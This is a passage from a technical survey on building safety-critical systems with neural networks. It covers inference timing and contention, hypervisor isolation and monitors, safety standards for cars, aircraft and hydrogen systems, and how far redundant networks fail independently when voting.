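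Contention can have a much larger effect. The 2026 paper *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* describes tests of an image classifier on a chip with both an ordinary processor and a GPU, a graphics processor that also accelerates neural networks. The average inference times were as follows.

| Where the network ran | No other load | Ordinary processor 75% loaded |
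|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor | 14.5 ms | 73.7 ms |
| GPU | 10.6 ms | About 10.6 ms |

A camera taking 30 images per second delivers one every 33 ms, so the slowed network would fall behind. A car at 30 metres per second would travel 2.2 metres before each result was ready. The classifier's answers hardly changed, so testing accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

The GPU's apparent advantage may be partly due to the different inference software and number formats the two versions used. The extra load was also on the CPU, so the result doesn't show what happens when a second network competes for the GPU.

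Even when nothing else is using a GPU, it usually depends on a CPU to start each inference. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) tested this dependence with five networks on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card. When other programs kept the host computer busy, typical inference times stayed much the same, but occasional inferences took far longer, even though the program that started them had a CPU core to itself. The long delays did not appear in repeated runs of a version that stayed on the GPU and didn't need to be started each time.

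Several networks on one accelerator are harder still to analyse. Biondi, Nesti and colleagues point out in *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning* that most inference software aims at good average speed and that some accelerators can't interrupt a calculation at short notice. If a network due every 4 ms shares such an accelerator with one that takes 6 ms, the first network will miss its deadline whenever it has to wait for the whole of the other's calculation, even if it has higher priority. The manufacturer's driver may also decide the order in which jobs reach the accelerator, and nobody outside the company can analyse that order if the driver's code is secret.

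The work after the network finishes can also vary. An object detector often proposes several overlapping boxes for the same pedestrian, and an ordinary program compares the boxes and removes duplicates. In the worst case, it compares every pair, which takes 190 comparisons for 20 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000. Limiting the number of boxes bounds the program's worst-case time, but in a crowd the limit may cause the system to miss a real person.

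### Why measurements don't give a worst case

The longest execution time measured in testing is only a lower bound on the true worst case. *Analyzing Responsiveness* (2025), a set of NC State course slides, therefore calls analyzing execution times safe and measuring them unsafe. But a safe analysis needs a detailed hardware model, and Davis notes that caches and similar features make an accurate bound difficult to obtain even for ordinary processors.

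Statistics can only partly replace the missing bound on inference time. *Robust DNN Partitioning and Resource Allocation Under Uncertain Inference Time* (2025) summarises an earlier study that found many outliers in inference times on several generations of iPhone chips. On one chip, the A11, the times roughly followed a normal distribution, which has no maximum.

Suppose inference takes 10 ms on average with a standard deviation of 1 ms, and the deadline is 15 ms. If the times followed a normal distribution, about one inference in 3.5 million would be late. At 30 images per second, that is one late result about every 32 hours, far more often than the ASIL D target allows for dangerous failures. Outliers would make late results more frequent. One late image is rarely dangerous in itself, but a system of this kind must be able to cope with late results.

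### Isolation with a hypervisor

Biondi and colleagues propose isolating the neural network from the parts of the system that must always meet their deadlines. They use a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into virtual ones, to separate two operating systems. Linux runs the neural network and handles the accelerator and cameras, because the necessary drivers often exist only for large operating systems. A small real-time operating system runs a simple backup controller, and only this side can access the actuators.

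The neural network sends its commands to the real-time side, where a monitor checks whether each one arrives by its deadline and whether it looks dangerous. If a command is late, is missing or appears dangerous, the backup controller takes over. The monitor must also avoid switching back to the network too soon, since rapid changes between controllers could make the car unstable.

If the hypervisor works correctly, Linux can crash, freeze or be compromised without stopping the real-time side. Only the hypervisor and the real-time side would then need certification. Isolation does not ensure that inference finishes on time, so the proposal includes a special inference engine that would give the monitor time limits. Because the engine runs on the uncertified side, it is safer to rely on the monitor's own clock and use the engine's limits only to avoid needless switches.

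The two sides may still share the memory connection and a cache. Suppose the network's memory traffic lengthens the throttle task in the three-task example from 1 ms to 2 ms. The throttle and comparison tasks would then take 10 of every 12 ms, leaving only 2 ms for the torque estimate, which needs 3 ms. To prevent this, designers can reserve part of the cache for the real-time side and limit the other side's memory traffic.

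### Dividing the accelerator

*DARIS* (2025) describes a scheduler that divides a GPU's processing units into groups and distributes neural networks among them. It splits each network into stages and gives each task a high or low priority. Short stages help, as short pieces do in a cyclic executive, because an urgent task can start between them.

The scheduler in *DARIS* predicts how long a network will take from the longest of its recent run times. *DARIS* describes this as more optimistic than a conventional worst-case estimate and intends it for soft real-time systems, in which a late result reduces quality but doesn't count as a failure. Dividing the accelerator among several networks can reduce delays, but it doesn't guarantee a hard deadline. Running only one network at a time is simpler, and *DARIS* describes its timing as predictable. The accelerator then gets less work done, but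 that may be a worthwhile trade-off for a brake.

### A fallback answer at the deadline

A system can guarantee some answer by its deadline even if it can't guarantee when the network will finish. In the three-task example, the torque task has 5 ms. It could spend the first 0.5 ms looking up a rough value in a table and then start the network. If the network finishes within the remaining 4.5 ms, its estimate replaces the rough one. Otherwise, a timer stops the network and the system uses the table value. The lookup comes first because a program that waited until the deadline to do it would be late.

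The fallback can also be the network's previous answer, but only while that answer remains valid. An engine's torque may change little in 12 ms, whereas a pedestrian can step into the road between two images. The supervisor therefore has to record the age of each answer and count consecutive late results. After too many, it should stop relying on the network and switch to a reduced mode or a safe state. This pattern guarantees an output on time if the timer and the fallback don't depend on the accelerator, but the quality of that output depends entirely on the fallback.

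Some networks can provide the fallback themselves, because extra output layers partway through produce a rough answer early and better ones later. Suppose the torque network takes 6 ms under contention and has extra outputs after 2 and 4 ms. When the timer stops it at 5 ms, the system uses the second answer. Engineers then need a worst-case time only for the first output, but they have to test the accuracy of every output separately, because any of them may control the car.

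Other networks use the same layers to save time on easy inputs, stopping as soon as an early output's confidence is high enough. This makes the average inference faster but does not improve the worst case, because a difficult image still has to pass through the whole network, including the extra output layers.

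## Which assumptions does a learned component break, and how do safety standards respond?

A neural network can meet every deadline and still give the wrong answer. The classical patterns detect or mask wrong answers, but they rely on assumptions engineers formed while working with hardware and hand-written programs.

### Five assumptions behind the classical patterns

| What the patterns assume | Does a neural network meet it? | Patterns that depend on it |
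|---|---|---|
| Engineers can specify what counts as a wrong output | Yes for a physical quantity such as torque, only partly for "pedestrian" | Monitor-Actuator, Sanity Check, 3-Level Safety Monitoring, Recovery Block, Acceptance Voting, N-Self Checking Programming |
| Faults are rare, or review can remove them | No, some wrong outputs remain after the best training | Both Duplex patterns, Triple Modular Redundancy, M-out-of-N, N-Version Programming |
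| A failure shows itself, for example as silence, lateness or an impossible value | Rarely | Watchdog, Safety Executive, Protected Single Channel |
| Channels fail separately | No for identical copies, uncertain for different networks | Both Duplex patterns, Triple Modular Redundancy, M-out-of-N, N-Version Programming |
| Tests can cover the possible inputs | No for camera images, sometimes for a few numbers | Every pattern whose coverage figure comes from tests |

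An engineer can write down the correct throttle opening for each pedal position, but nobody can write a similar rule for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. This is the main reason for using a neural network to detect them. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, call the difference between intended and specified behaviour the semantic gap. They trace it to weights that no developer chose directly and to surroundings too complex to describe fully. For a driverless regional train, they divide a vague requirement such as robustness into named conditions, like fog and heavy rain, and set a pass-or-fail criterion for each. These criteria make part of the specification testable, but they cover only the listed conditions.

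A programmer can fix a variable that is too small by changing one line. If a network misses cyclists at dusk, however, an engineer has to add images and retrain it, which may change every weight. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, point out that the whole system then needs validating again, because nobody can trace the effects of retraining in detail.

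Failures are also hard to detect. If a network misses a pedestrian, it produces the same output as for an empty road, on time and in the right format. Serban, in *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty*, considers end-to-end systems, in which a single network turns camera images directly into steering commands. In these systems, fault detection is reduced to checking whether the network is running, which a watchdog can do.

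If one of three identical networks misses a pedestrian in an image, the other two will miss it too, so a vote among them only protects against hardware faults. Serban argues that diverse redundancy is impossible as well, because only neural networks are accurate enough for tasks such as object recognition and they all share the same weaknesses. This is a strong claim, and Serban doesn't measure how often different networks fail on the same inputs.

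A grey image of only 10 × 10 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10²⁴¹ possible values, too many to test exhaustively. But a torque network with three 8-bit inputs has only 16.8 million input combinations, and a test rig could run all of them in 14 hours at 3 milliseconds each. The network's output is also a single number with known physical limits, so its range can be checked. Serban's remark that range checks are impossible therefore applies to image recognition but not to every learned component.

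### Performance insufficiency as a third category

Suppose a car's camera system misses a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk. The remedy depends on the cause:

- If a flipped bit changed one of the network's weights (a random fault), a second computer would help.
- If the code that resizes the images contains a mistake (a systematic fault), a programmer can correct it.
- If the network did not learn to recognise such pedestrians (a performance insufficiency), the remedies are more training data, another kind of sensor, or a rule against using the system at dusk.

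A performance insufficiency resembles a systematic fault because a network with frozen weights always gives the same answer to the same image. But engineers can also describe it with a probability, as they do for random faults. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that the chance comes from the inputs. If P(x) is the probability of meeting input *x*, and 1_f(x) is 1 when the network's answer to *x* is wrong and 0 when it is right, then

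P(wrong answer) = Σ 1_f(x)·P(x)

Suppose a car's neural network misses 2% of pedestrians in daylight and 20% at dusk. If 5% of encounters happen at dusk, it misses 2.9% overall. If the manufacturer then sells the car in a place where 30% of encounters happen at dusk, the overall rate rises to 7.4%, although the network has not changed. A network's failure rate is therefore meaningful only together with a description of where and when people will use it, called the operational design domain.

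Ordinary software bugs also depend on the inputs, so in principle they have a rate of this kind too. Pai notes that aviation software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and concentrate on finding and correcting mistakes. Developers can reasonably aim to release a small program with no known bugs, but they release a network knowing it will be wrong on some inputs, usually without knowing which ones.

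### What a monitor would have to know

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines the patterns used in aircraft one at a time to see what happens when the main function is a neural network. It reasons from basic principles and reports no measurements from a built system.

The simplest pattern is a single channel, in which the network has to meet every safety requirement by itself. Fenn and colleagues consider this acceptable only where the requirements are minimal.

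The active-monitor pattern resembles Monitor-Actuator, with a monitor that blocks or flags the output of the main function. A simple range check may not be enough here, because a wrong answer can be well within the range. Fenn and colleagues consider several other things a monitor could use, and each requires some knowledge about the network:

- **The inputs.** The monitor must know roughly which output is correct for each input, and nobody could write that down for the network in the first place.
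- **The outputs alone.** The monitor doesn't need to know how the network works, but it does need a definition of a safe output. "No obstacle ahead" is safe on an empty road and deadly on a crowded one.
- **The conditions.** A separate light sensor, for example, can tell the monitor that it is too dark for a network trained in daylight. This works only if the engineers know which conditions make the network unreliable.
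- **Unfamiliar inputs.** A monitor can look for images unlike the training data, but many such monitors are themselves learned. Inputs that look familiar and still cause errors are harder to catch, because nobody knew about them beforehand.

Giving the monitor its own sensors is controversial. Jha, Rushby and Shankar, cited by Fenn and colleagues, object that the main system will surely have better sensors and more computing power than its monitor, so the monitor should use the same inputs. That would give the monitor a better view of the road, but a dirty lens would affect both systems.

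The backup pattern has no monitor, so the main function has to detect its own failure and hand over to the backup, which neural networks are poorly equipped to do. Fenn and colleagues therefore combine a monitor with a conventional backup, which is the basic form of runtime assurance. The more often the backup is in control, the better it must be. A controller that can only drive the car home slowly may be acceptable if it is needed once a year, but not if the monitor switches to it whenever the sun is low.

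### Why it is hard to divide up the safety requirements

Aviation software has a development assurance level, from A (the strictest) to E, that sets how rigorously engineers must develop it. In a conventional system whose overall level is A, engineers can develop the monitor and backup to level A and the complex main function to level C. This is similar to ASIL decomposition in cars.

With a network as the main function, the same arrangement has three conditions:

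1. The network must still reach level C, and the designers may claim this reduction only once in the whole design.
2. The monitor must detect every failure condition of the network in all operating conditions.
3. No failure of the network may disable the monitor.

Isolation can achieve the third condition. Fenn and colleagues doubt that anyone can meet the other two, since there was no agreed way to show that a network had reached any particular level. The parts are also not fully separate, because the monitor switches based on what the network's developers found about where it performs badly. Information gathered under level C rules therefore determines how a level A component behaves.

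Failure rates raise a similar problem, because the share of errors a monitor may miss depends on how often the main program makes them. Suppose a system may fail dangerously at most 10⁻⁸ times per hour. If the main program makes one dangerous error in 100,000 hours, its monitor can miss one error in a thousand. If a network makes one in 100 hours, its monitor can miss only one in a million. If nobody knows the network's rate, nobody can calculate how many errors the monitor may miss. Fenn and colleagues found no broadly accepted method for determining that rate. They mention a European report that claimed to have one for an aviation application but withheld the details.

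*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a network that estimates how full a car's battery is, applies the same reasoning to safety integrity levels. Unless the monitor can intervene in every failure mode, some of the safety requirements still apply to the network. For example, a monitor that only checks that the estimate is between 0 and 100% would not react to an estimate of 60% for a battery at 20%, so the requirement to prevent that error would still apply to the network.

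### Newer patterns for learned functions

Fenn and colleagues also review three patterns that other researchers had proposed for machine learning.

Value overriding replaces an uncertain estimate with a cautious one. If a network estimates the grip between tyres and road but reports high uncertainty, the car assumes the worst case, such as ice. An adaptive version allows more uncertainty when the situation seems less risky. Both versions fail when the network reports low uncertainty for a wrong estimate, and the adaptive one also needs reliable perception to judge the risk. Fenn and colleagues think regulators are unlikely to accept it for critical aircraft functions, because airworthiness rules require safety margins for conditions that nobody can foresee.

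Function modification corrects the network's output. For example, after an object detector draws a box around each obstacle, an ordinary program enlarges the box enough to cover the whole obstacle. The amount of enlargement comes from a proof based on how well the boxes overlapped the real objects in training. The guarantee helps when a box is inaccurate, but not when the network misses an obstacle, because then there is no box to enlarge.

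Input partitioning gives different inputs to different channels. In an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones, several small networks handle most situations and a lookup table handles the ones where they perform badly. Formal verification, which proves a property mathematically for all inputs in a range, shows that the networks and the table agree where they should. The networks save a lot of memory and power, but the pattern does not lower their safety requirements, because only one channel handles each input and no other channel can correct its errors.

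Fenn and colleagues conclude that the established patterns remain valid in principle but need adapting to the ways networks fail, and that the extra complexity of the monitors may make the patterns more expensive. They recommend a new catalogue of patterns for untrusted components.

Serban earlier argued for such patterns without presenting any, and suggested three directions that differ in how much responsibility the network has. In one, the network has none, and conventional components decide whether to carry out its proposals. The network itself would then need only a watchdog or identical copies. But the difficulty moves to the conventional components, which need the same knowledge that Fenn and colleagues require of a monitor.

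In another direction, the network carries part of the responsibility, and the system rejects answers that are uncertain or break a simple rule. Serban's example is a drone that rejects any bird detection at high altitude, on the assumption that birds do not fly that high. Even a simple rule like this needs evidence, since an airliner collided with a vulture at about 11,300 metres in 1973. In the last direction, the component carries full responsibility, and the designer chooses a less powerful algorithm with provable safety properties.

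### The general standards and their usage levels

Morikawa and Matsubara point out that IEC 61508 recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults. They looked in that standard and in ISO 26262 for other ways to allow it, and found five possible concepts: an independent monitor, redundant networks, an assessed training process, a measured rate of dangerous failures, and a record of safe use.

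Morikawa and Matsubara argue for redundancy by extending a hardware rule from ISO 26262, which treats a combination of three or more independent faults as safe because it is so unlikely. They suggest treating wrong outputs from three independent networks the same way. But networks give wrong outputs far more often than chips fail. If each network misses a pedestrian in 10% of images, three independent networks all miss the same one in 0.1% of images, or about once every 33 seconds at 30 images per second.

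The first international document on the subject is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). As a technical report, it gives guidance but no requirements that a product could be certified against. It classifies applications by usage level, meaning what the AI does in the application.

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | It is part of a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically |
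| A2 | It is part of a safety-related system but makes no such decisions, for example because it only does diagnosis |
| B1 and B2 | Engineers use it only as a tool during development |
| C | It is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | It is outside the safety function and sufficiently separated to have no effect on it |

A second scale, the technology class, rates how well existing methods suit the AI. Engineers can develop and review class I technology entirely under existing safety standards, class II only partly, and class III not at all. At the same usage level, a small network with a few numerical inputs would be much easier to justify than a large one that processes camera images.

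Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, list three architectural measures from the report: a backup that doesn't use AI, a supervisor that limits the AI to safe actions, and redundant learned components with a voter. The developer still has to decide how good each part must be. According to Flehmig and colleagues, the report makes no recommendation for some gaps. A successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still a committee draft when they wrote.

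### A hydrogen system at usage level D

Flehmig and colleagues designed a system for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen becomes flammable in air at a concentration of 4%. If a sensor detects that much, a conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps. Shutdowns are expensive, so the researchers added a forecast that gives operators time to ventilate the room or slow the refuelling.

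1. Seven small neural networks estimate the size of a leak from the first ten seconds of sensor readings.
2. A statistical model predicts how the gas will spread and how uncertain the prediction is.
3. A display warns the operators if the concentration is likely to approach 4%, and they decide what to do.
4. If the gas reaches 4%, the shutdown happens automatically, whatever the forecast says.

The AI receives copies of the shutdown system's sensor readings but cannot control the valves. A rule-based check rejects missing or frozen readings before they reach the AI, and another component is meant to flag unfamiliar inputs. The researchers classify the AI as usage level D, which is their own interpretation of the report.

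The separation matters because the forecasts are still rough. The average error on test data was 1.8 percentage points of hydrogen when the model used the true leak size, and 2.5 points when it used the networks' estimate, as it would in real use. An error of 2.5 points is more than half of the 4% limit, though the averages include concentrations far above the limit, so the error near 4% may be smaller. The data came from experiments and simulations of a channel 5.8 metres long, and Flehmig and colleagues say that the model would need retraining for a ship. The forecasts are too inaccurate to base a shutdown on, but they may be useful in addition to a reliable shutdown.

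Even at level D, the AI can affect safety through the operators. Suppose the shutdown fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If operators rely on reassuring forecasts and ventilate less often, the shutdown might be needed five times a year instead of once, and the expected time between failures would fall from 1,000 years to 200. The engineers who set the target for the shutdown should therefore not count on any benefit from the forecasts, and should check that the forecasts don't make operators less careful.

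### Standards for cars and aircraft

For road vehicles, ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without any fault. Developers have to look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle, that expose a performance insufficiency. They then improve the function, restrict where it works or make it hand control to the driver, and test the car to find conditions nobody thought of. The standard doesn't specify how many missed pedestrians are acceptable, so the manufacturer has to set and justify that target.

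ISO/PAS 8800, *Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), connects ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 for learned components in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers safety requirements for the component, the training and test data, architectural measures such as redundancy and monitoring, and checks after the vehicle is on sale. The developer chooses the measures and has to explain in an assurance argument why they are enough.

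In aviation, the European regulator EASA has developed learning assurance, a process for showing that the data, training and finished model are good enough. Its 2024 concept paper covers applications that assist people or work with them. Fenn and colleagues noted in 2023 that EASA's earlier guidance did not yet support highly critical functions. SAE and EUROCAE, which write many of the industry's standards, are working on a joint process standard for learned components, which was still unpublished when Pai wrote in 2025. Fenn and colleagues, two of whom sat on the committee, described the standard's guidance on architecture as largely implicit. A designer choosing a pattern for a critical aircraft function therefore gets little direct help from EASA or the planned standard.

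### Patterns from SAFEXPLAIN and an architecture modelled on E-Gas

SAFEXPLAIN, a project funded by the European Union, set out to fill this gap with reusable, increasingly complex safety patterns for different usage levels. CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI*, the project's report for the period to March 2024, describes architectures in which the learned component supplies extra information, intervenes in how the system manages safety, or carries out the safety function itself.

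The project also developed checks on whether to trust a prediction. They distinguish inputs unlike the training data, such as a dog when the system was trained only on people, from familiar inputs that the network still can't handle reliably. A third problem is an image with too little information, for instance because one object hides another. More training may help with the dog, but it can't reveal a hidden pedestrian. By March 2024, the partners had moved their car, space and railway applications to an Nvidia Orin computer but had not yet finished evaluating them.

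Agirre, Yarza and Abella propose a modular reference architecture that aligns with ISO/IEC TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800 and is inspired by E-Gas, the three-level design for throttle control. On an Nvidia Jetson Orin, they apply it to three safety patterns, each of which adds further protection.

Some of the three E-Gas levels transfer to a learned component better than others. At level 1, the network can replace the normal control program. Level 3 can send the computer a stored image with a known answer, which may reveal damaged hardware or corrupted weights. But a network that recognises the stored image may still miss a pedestrian on the road. That leaves level 2 to catch performance insufficiencies, and for this it would need its own source of information about the road, such as radar.

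### From a system target to a model target

A safety target applies to the whole system, but the developers of a network need to know how many images it may get wrong. Pai shows how to derive that number from the system's target, using the example of an emergency braking system in a taxiing aircraft. The system uses a camera to detect no-entry signs and warns the crew if they approach one. The pilots also watch for signs, so a failure of the warning counts as minor.

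1. The permitted rate for a minor failure is 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. A fault tree, which divides a system failure among its possible causes, allows 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for signs that the learned component misses.
3. An average flight passes two such signs, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.
4. The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign. The component confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, so it fails if the network misses seven or more.

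If the network misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, independently of the other images, the M-out-of-N formula gives the probability *P* of at least seven misses in 12 images:

| Images missed (p) | Signs missed (P) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 12.4% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 20% | 4 × 10⁻³ |

The network can therefore miss up to 12.4% of images. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin. A miss rate this high is acceptable here because the network gets 12 chances.

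The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent. Twelve images of the same sign, taken seconds apart, are very similar, so a network that misses a dirty sign in one image will probably miss it in the next. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is so dirty that the network never recognises it, but the network always recognises the others. It then misses 0.1% of images, which is a hundredth of the permitted rate, but it also misses 0.1% of signs, which is five times what the target allows.

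Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and uses the formula only to set requirements, not to show that a network meets them. Testers must use realistic sequences. They must also check the original target for whole signs, because the 10% limit alone doesn't guarantee it. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, so Pai calls the requirements too optimistic.

Pai also estimates how many test images the developers need. To measure the miss rate to within *ε*, with a probability of at most *δ* that the error is larger, they need at least

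η = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent samples. With *ε* = 0.012, half the margin between 10% and 12.4%, and *δ* = 0.001, this gives 26,393. Many pictures of one sign don't count as many independent samples, so the developers would have to photograph a large number of signs in different conditions.

Checking the target for whole signs directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss, which is a lot of work but possible. For a car function limited to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, the same calculation gives 300 million hours of driving without a failure. That much testing is impossible, so the rest of the system has to make most of the network's errors harmless.

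## Do redundant neural networks fail independently enough for voting to help?

A second copy of a neural network protects against a broken chip, but it doesn't correct errors the network has learned. To correct those, designers need different networks, sensors or methods, and the benefit depends on how often these are wrong at the same time.

### The same network on two chips

A network with frozen weights normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020) reports that a trained network's output never changed when it was given one image 10,000 times. If two copies on separate chips disagree about the same image, one of the chips probably has a fault. Comparing the copies doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it works for a pedestrian detector as well as for a throttle program.

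Running the network twice on one chip is cheaper. This catches a brief disturbance during one of the runs but misses a flipped bit in the stored weights, because both runs read the same wrong weight. A checksum, a number calculated from all the weights, can reveal such a change.

*Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults* (2025), which studies a neural network accelerator, notes that redundant processors reduce power efficiency. They may also be unnecessary if most flipped bits do no harm. Researchers test this with fault injection, in which they flip bits on purpose and count how often the network's answer changes. In *Exploring the Trade-Off Between Structured Pruning and Fault Tolerance* (2026), for example, a tool flips one randomly chosen bit during each inference, anywhere in the inputs, weights, running sums or outputs.

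The damage from a bit flip depends on which bit flips and what number it is part of. A common 32-bit format has one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the digits. If the last digit bit of 0.5 flips, the number changes by 0.00000006. If the highest exponent bit flips, 0.5 becomes 1.7 × 10³⁸, but the same flip turns 2 into 0. *TreeFI* (2026) uses this dependence to choose which faults to inject, and needs up to 72 times fewer injections. Testing every fault is rarely possible. A network with 10 million weights in this format has 320 million weight bits, and each flip would need testing on many images.

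The share of bit flips that change the answer therefore varies from one network or chip to another. In the 32-bit format, flipping any of the 23 digit bits changes a number by at most half its value. Many accelerators use 8-bit weights, which limits how much a flip can change a weight, but they add up the products in a 32-bit register, where one flip can change the sum by more than a billion. A share measured on one kind of hardware is a poor estimate of the share on the other.

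The largest errors are also the easiest to catch. Engineers can record the largest value each layer produces on normal images, then have the program replace anything above that limit with either the limit or zero during operation. If a layer's values normally stay below 20, a value of 1.7 × 10³⁸ becomes 20 or 0, and the remaining layers may still reach the right answer. Hoang, Hanif and Shafique published one such design, FT-ClipAct, in 2020, and *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) cites it among earlier work on fault tolerance.

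Clipping needs roughly one comparison per number and no second computer. But it misses a bit flip that leaves the value within the allowed range, such as one that turns 3 into 12, and it can't help when the whole chip stops. An electronic brake needs a second computer anyway in case the first one stops, so clipping is most useful where the system can simply shut down or where the next answer soon replaces a wrong one.

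### Two networks and 10,000 handwritten digits

Doran and Reif also compared networks that differ from each other, using the 10,000 test images of MNIST, an old collection of handwritten digits. Two of the networks had the same type of layers but stored their numbers with different precision. One misread 42 digits and the other 39. If their errors were independent, the expected number of digits that both misread would be

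10,000 × 0.0042 × 0.0039 ≈ 0.16

In fact, they gave the same wrong answer on 24 digits, about 150 times as many.

| Comparison of the two answers | Digits |
|---|---|
| Both right | 9,946 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 24 |
| Different answers | 30 |

The published rates imply that the first network was right in 12 of the 30 disagreements, the second in 15 and neither in 3. A system that accepts only matching answers would therefore pass on 24 wrong digits, compared with 39 from the better network alone. This reduction is useful but far smaller than independent failures would give. About two thirds of each network's errors were on digits that the other also misread. In Knight and Leveson's experiment with ordinary programs, the shared fraction for groups of three versions was about 5%.

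The large overlap is not surprising, since the two networks were so similar. Doran and Reif also paired the first one with a network of a simpler type, which misread 160 digits, four times as many as the network it replaced. Even so, the new pair gave the same wrong answer on only 19 digits, five fewer than the original pair, though that difference could be chance. The new pair also disagreed on 158 digits instead of 30.

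Different training data helped even less. Doran and Reif trained two copies of the first network on separate halves of the 60,000 training images and added up their scores for each digit. The pair was right on 99.57% of the test images, compared with 99.58% for a single network trained on all the images. Training on half the data made each network slightly less accurate, and combining them only made up for the loss.

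### Some inputs are hard for every network

Proposals for redundant networks often assume more independence than this. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends voting among networks with different architectures, training data or starting weights. It cites the success of ensembles (groups of networks whose outputs are combined) and attributes that success to independent errors, but newer measurements don't support that explanation.

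In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five image networks to recognise skin diseases. All five misclassified the same 823 images. To estimate how many shared errors to expect by chance, the researchers shuffled each network's errors among the images 100,000 times, keeping its number of errors the same. The shuffled data usually contained between 0 and 3 images that all five got wrong.

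Six experienced dermatologists then examined 190 of the difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. Their diagnoses matched the recorded ones in 30% of the difficult cases and 66% of the others. Some of the difficult images were blurred or showed only part of the diseased skin. These results fit Eckhardt and Lee's explanation for ordinary programs, that separate versions fail together because some inputs are harder for all of them. However, the five networks also had the same training data and came from two design families, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

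Using more varied models doesn't necessarily remove the overlap in their errors. In *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026), Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues classified the land in an aerial image that records 204 bands of light instead of the usual three colours. Their ten models included several kinds of neural network and older statistical methods. In one training run, all ten were wrong on 1,779 of 39,191 test pixels. If ten models each missed 30% of the pixels independently, the expected number of pixels missed by all ten would be less than one.

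In most of the shared errors, the models confused the same two types of land. The researchers conclude that the recorded light doesn't distinguish the two well enough, although they tested only one scene. If so, an eleventh model would probably make the same mistake. Similarly, if a pedestrian's dark coat and the road behind it produce the same pixel values, adding another network to the same camera won't help.

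### Better models can share more of their errors

The overlap in errors can grow as networks improve. In the land survey, the errors of two models overlapped by 47% on average, and by 54% among the four best. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that more accurate language models agreed more often on wrong answers. Improvement probably removes errors on easy inputs first, leaving errors on inputs that are hard for all the models.

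A vote can then be worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them and the best single model on 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models failed on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Using models from different companies may not solve this. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that the errors of 15 models on estimation questions were strongly correlated, and that errors were not noticeably more alike within a model family than between families.

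Voting can still help when errors are correlated. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 programs written by AI agents, each on the same million inputs. A single program failed 387 times on average, while groups of three with a majority vote failed 131 times. These were ordinary programs, not neural networks that vote while the system runs, but the result shows that voting can reduce failures threefold even when programs share some errors. The reduction was about 19-fold for the programs in the 1986 experiment.

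### Which differences help?

In object detection, the design of the networks affects how often they fail together. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran seven detectors on images from a driving simulator. They counted how often every detector in a group was wrong about the same object, either by missing it or by reporting one that wasn't there. YOLOv8n, a small, fast detector, was wrong on 19.4% of objects alone. YOLOv8n and its close relative YOLOv5n were both wrong on 15.6%, while YOLOv8n and FCOS, a detector with a different design, were both wrong on 7.8%.

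These figures describe the best any vote could achieve, because a voter can't always tell which detector is right. They also come from one simulated town, but they suggest that a designer should measure the overlap between candidates instead of choosing the two with the highest individual scores.

Using different methods does not guarantee independent errors either. *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh et al., 2026) combines two learned methods, neither of them a neural network, to rate the severity of attacks on a computer network. One uses a large set of decision trees, and the other looks up the most similar past cases. They were wrong on 19.3% and 19.7% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong on 13.4%. The two methods had the same training data and the same 30 input measurements, which probably explains much of the overlap.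 When the researchers used a larger set of trees, the first method became slightly more accurate, but its errors became more strongly correlated with the second's.

A different sensor can supply information that the first one lacks. Low sun can blind a camera, for example, without affecting a radar's distance measurements. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that this advantage can disappear if a fault affects the data before the system combines them. A software fault may freeze or delay an image. A calibration fault makes the system use the wrong direction for a sensor that appears healthy. If a radar points 2 degrees to one side of its assumed direction, a pedestrian 50 metres away appears 1.7 metres from the true position, perhaps on the pavement instead of in the road. More training won't fix the resulting disagreement between the camera and radar.

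### An obstacle detector for driverless freight trains

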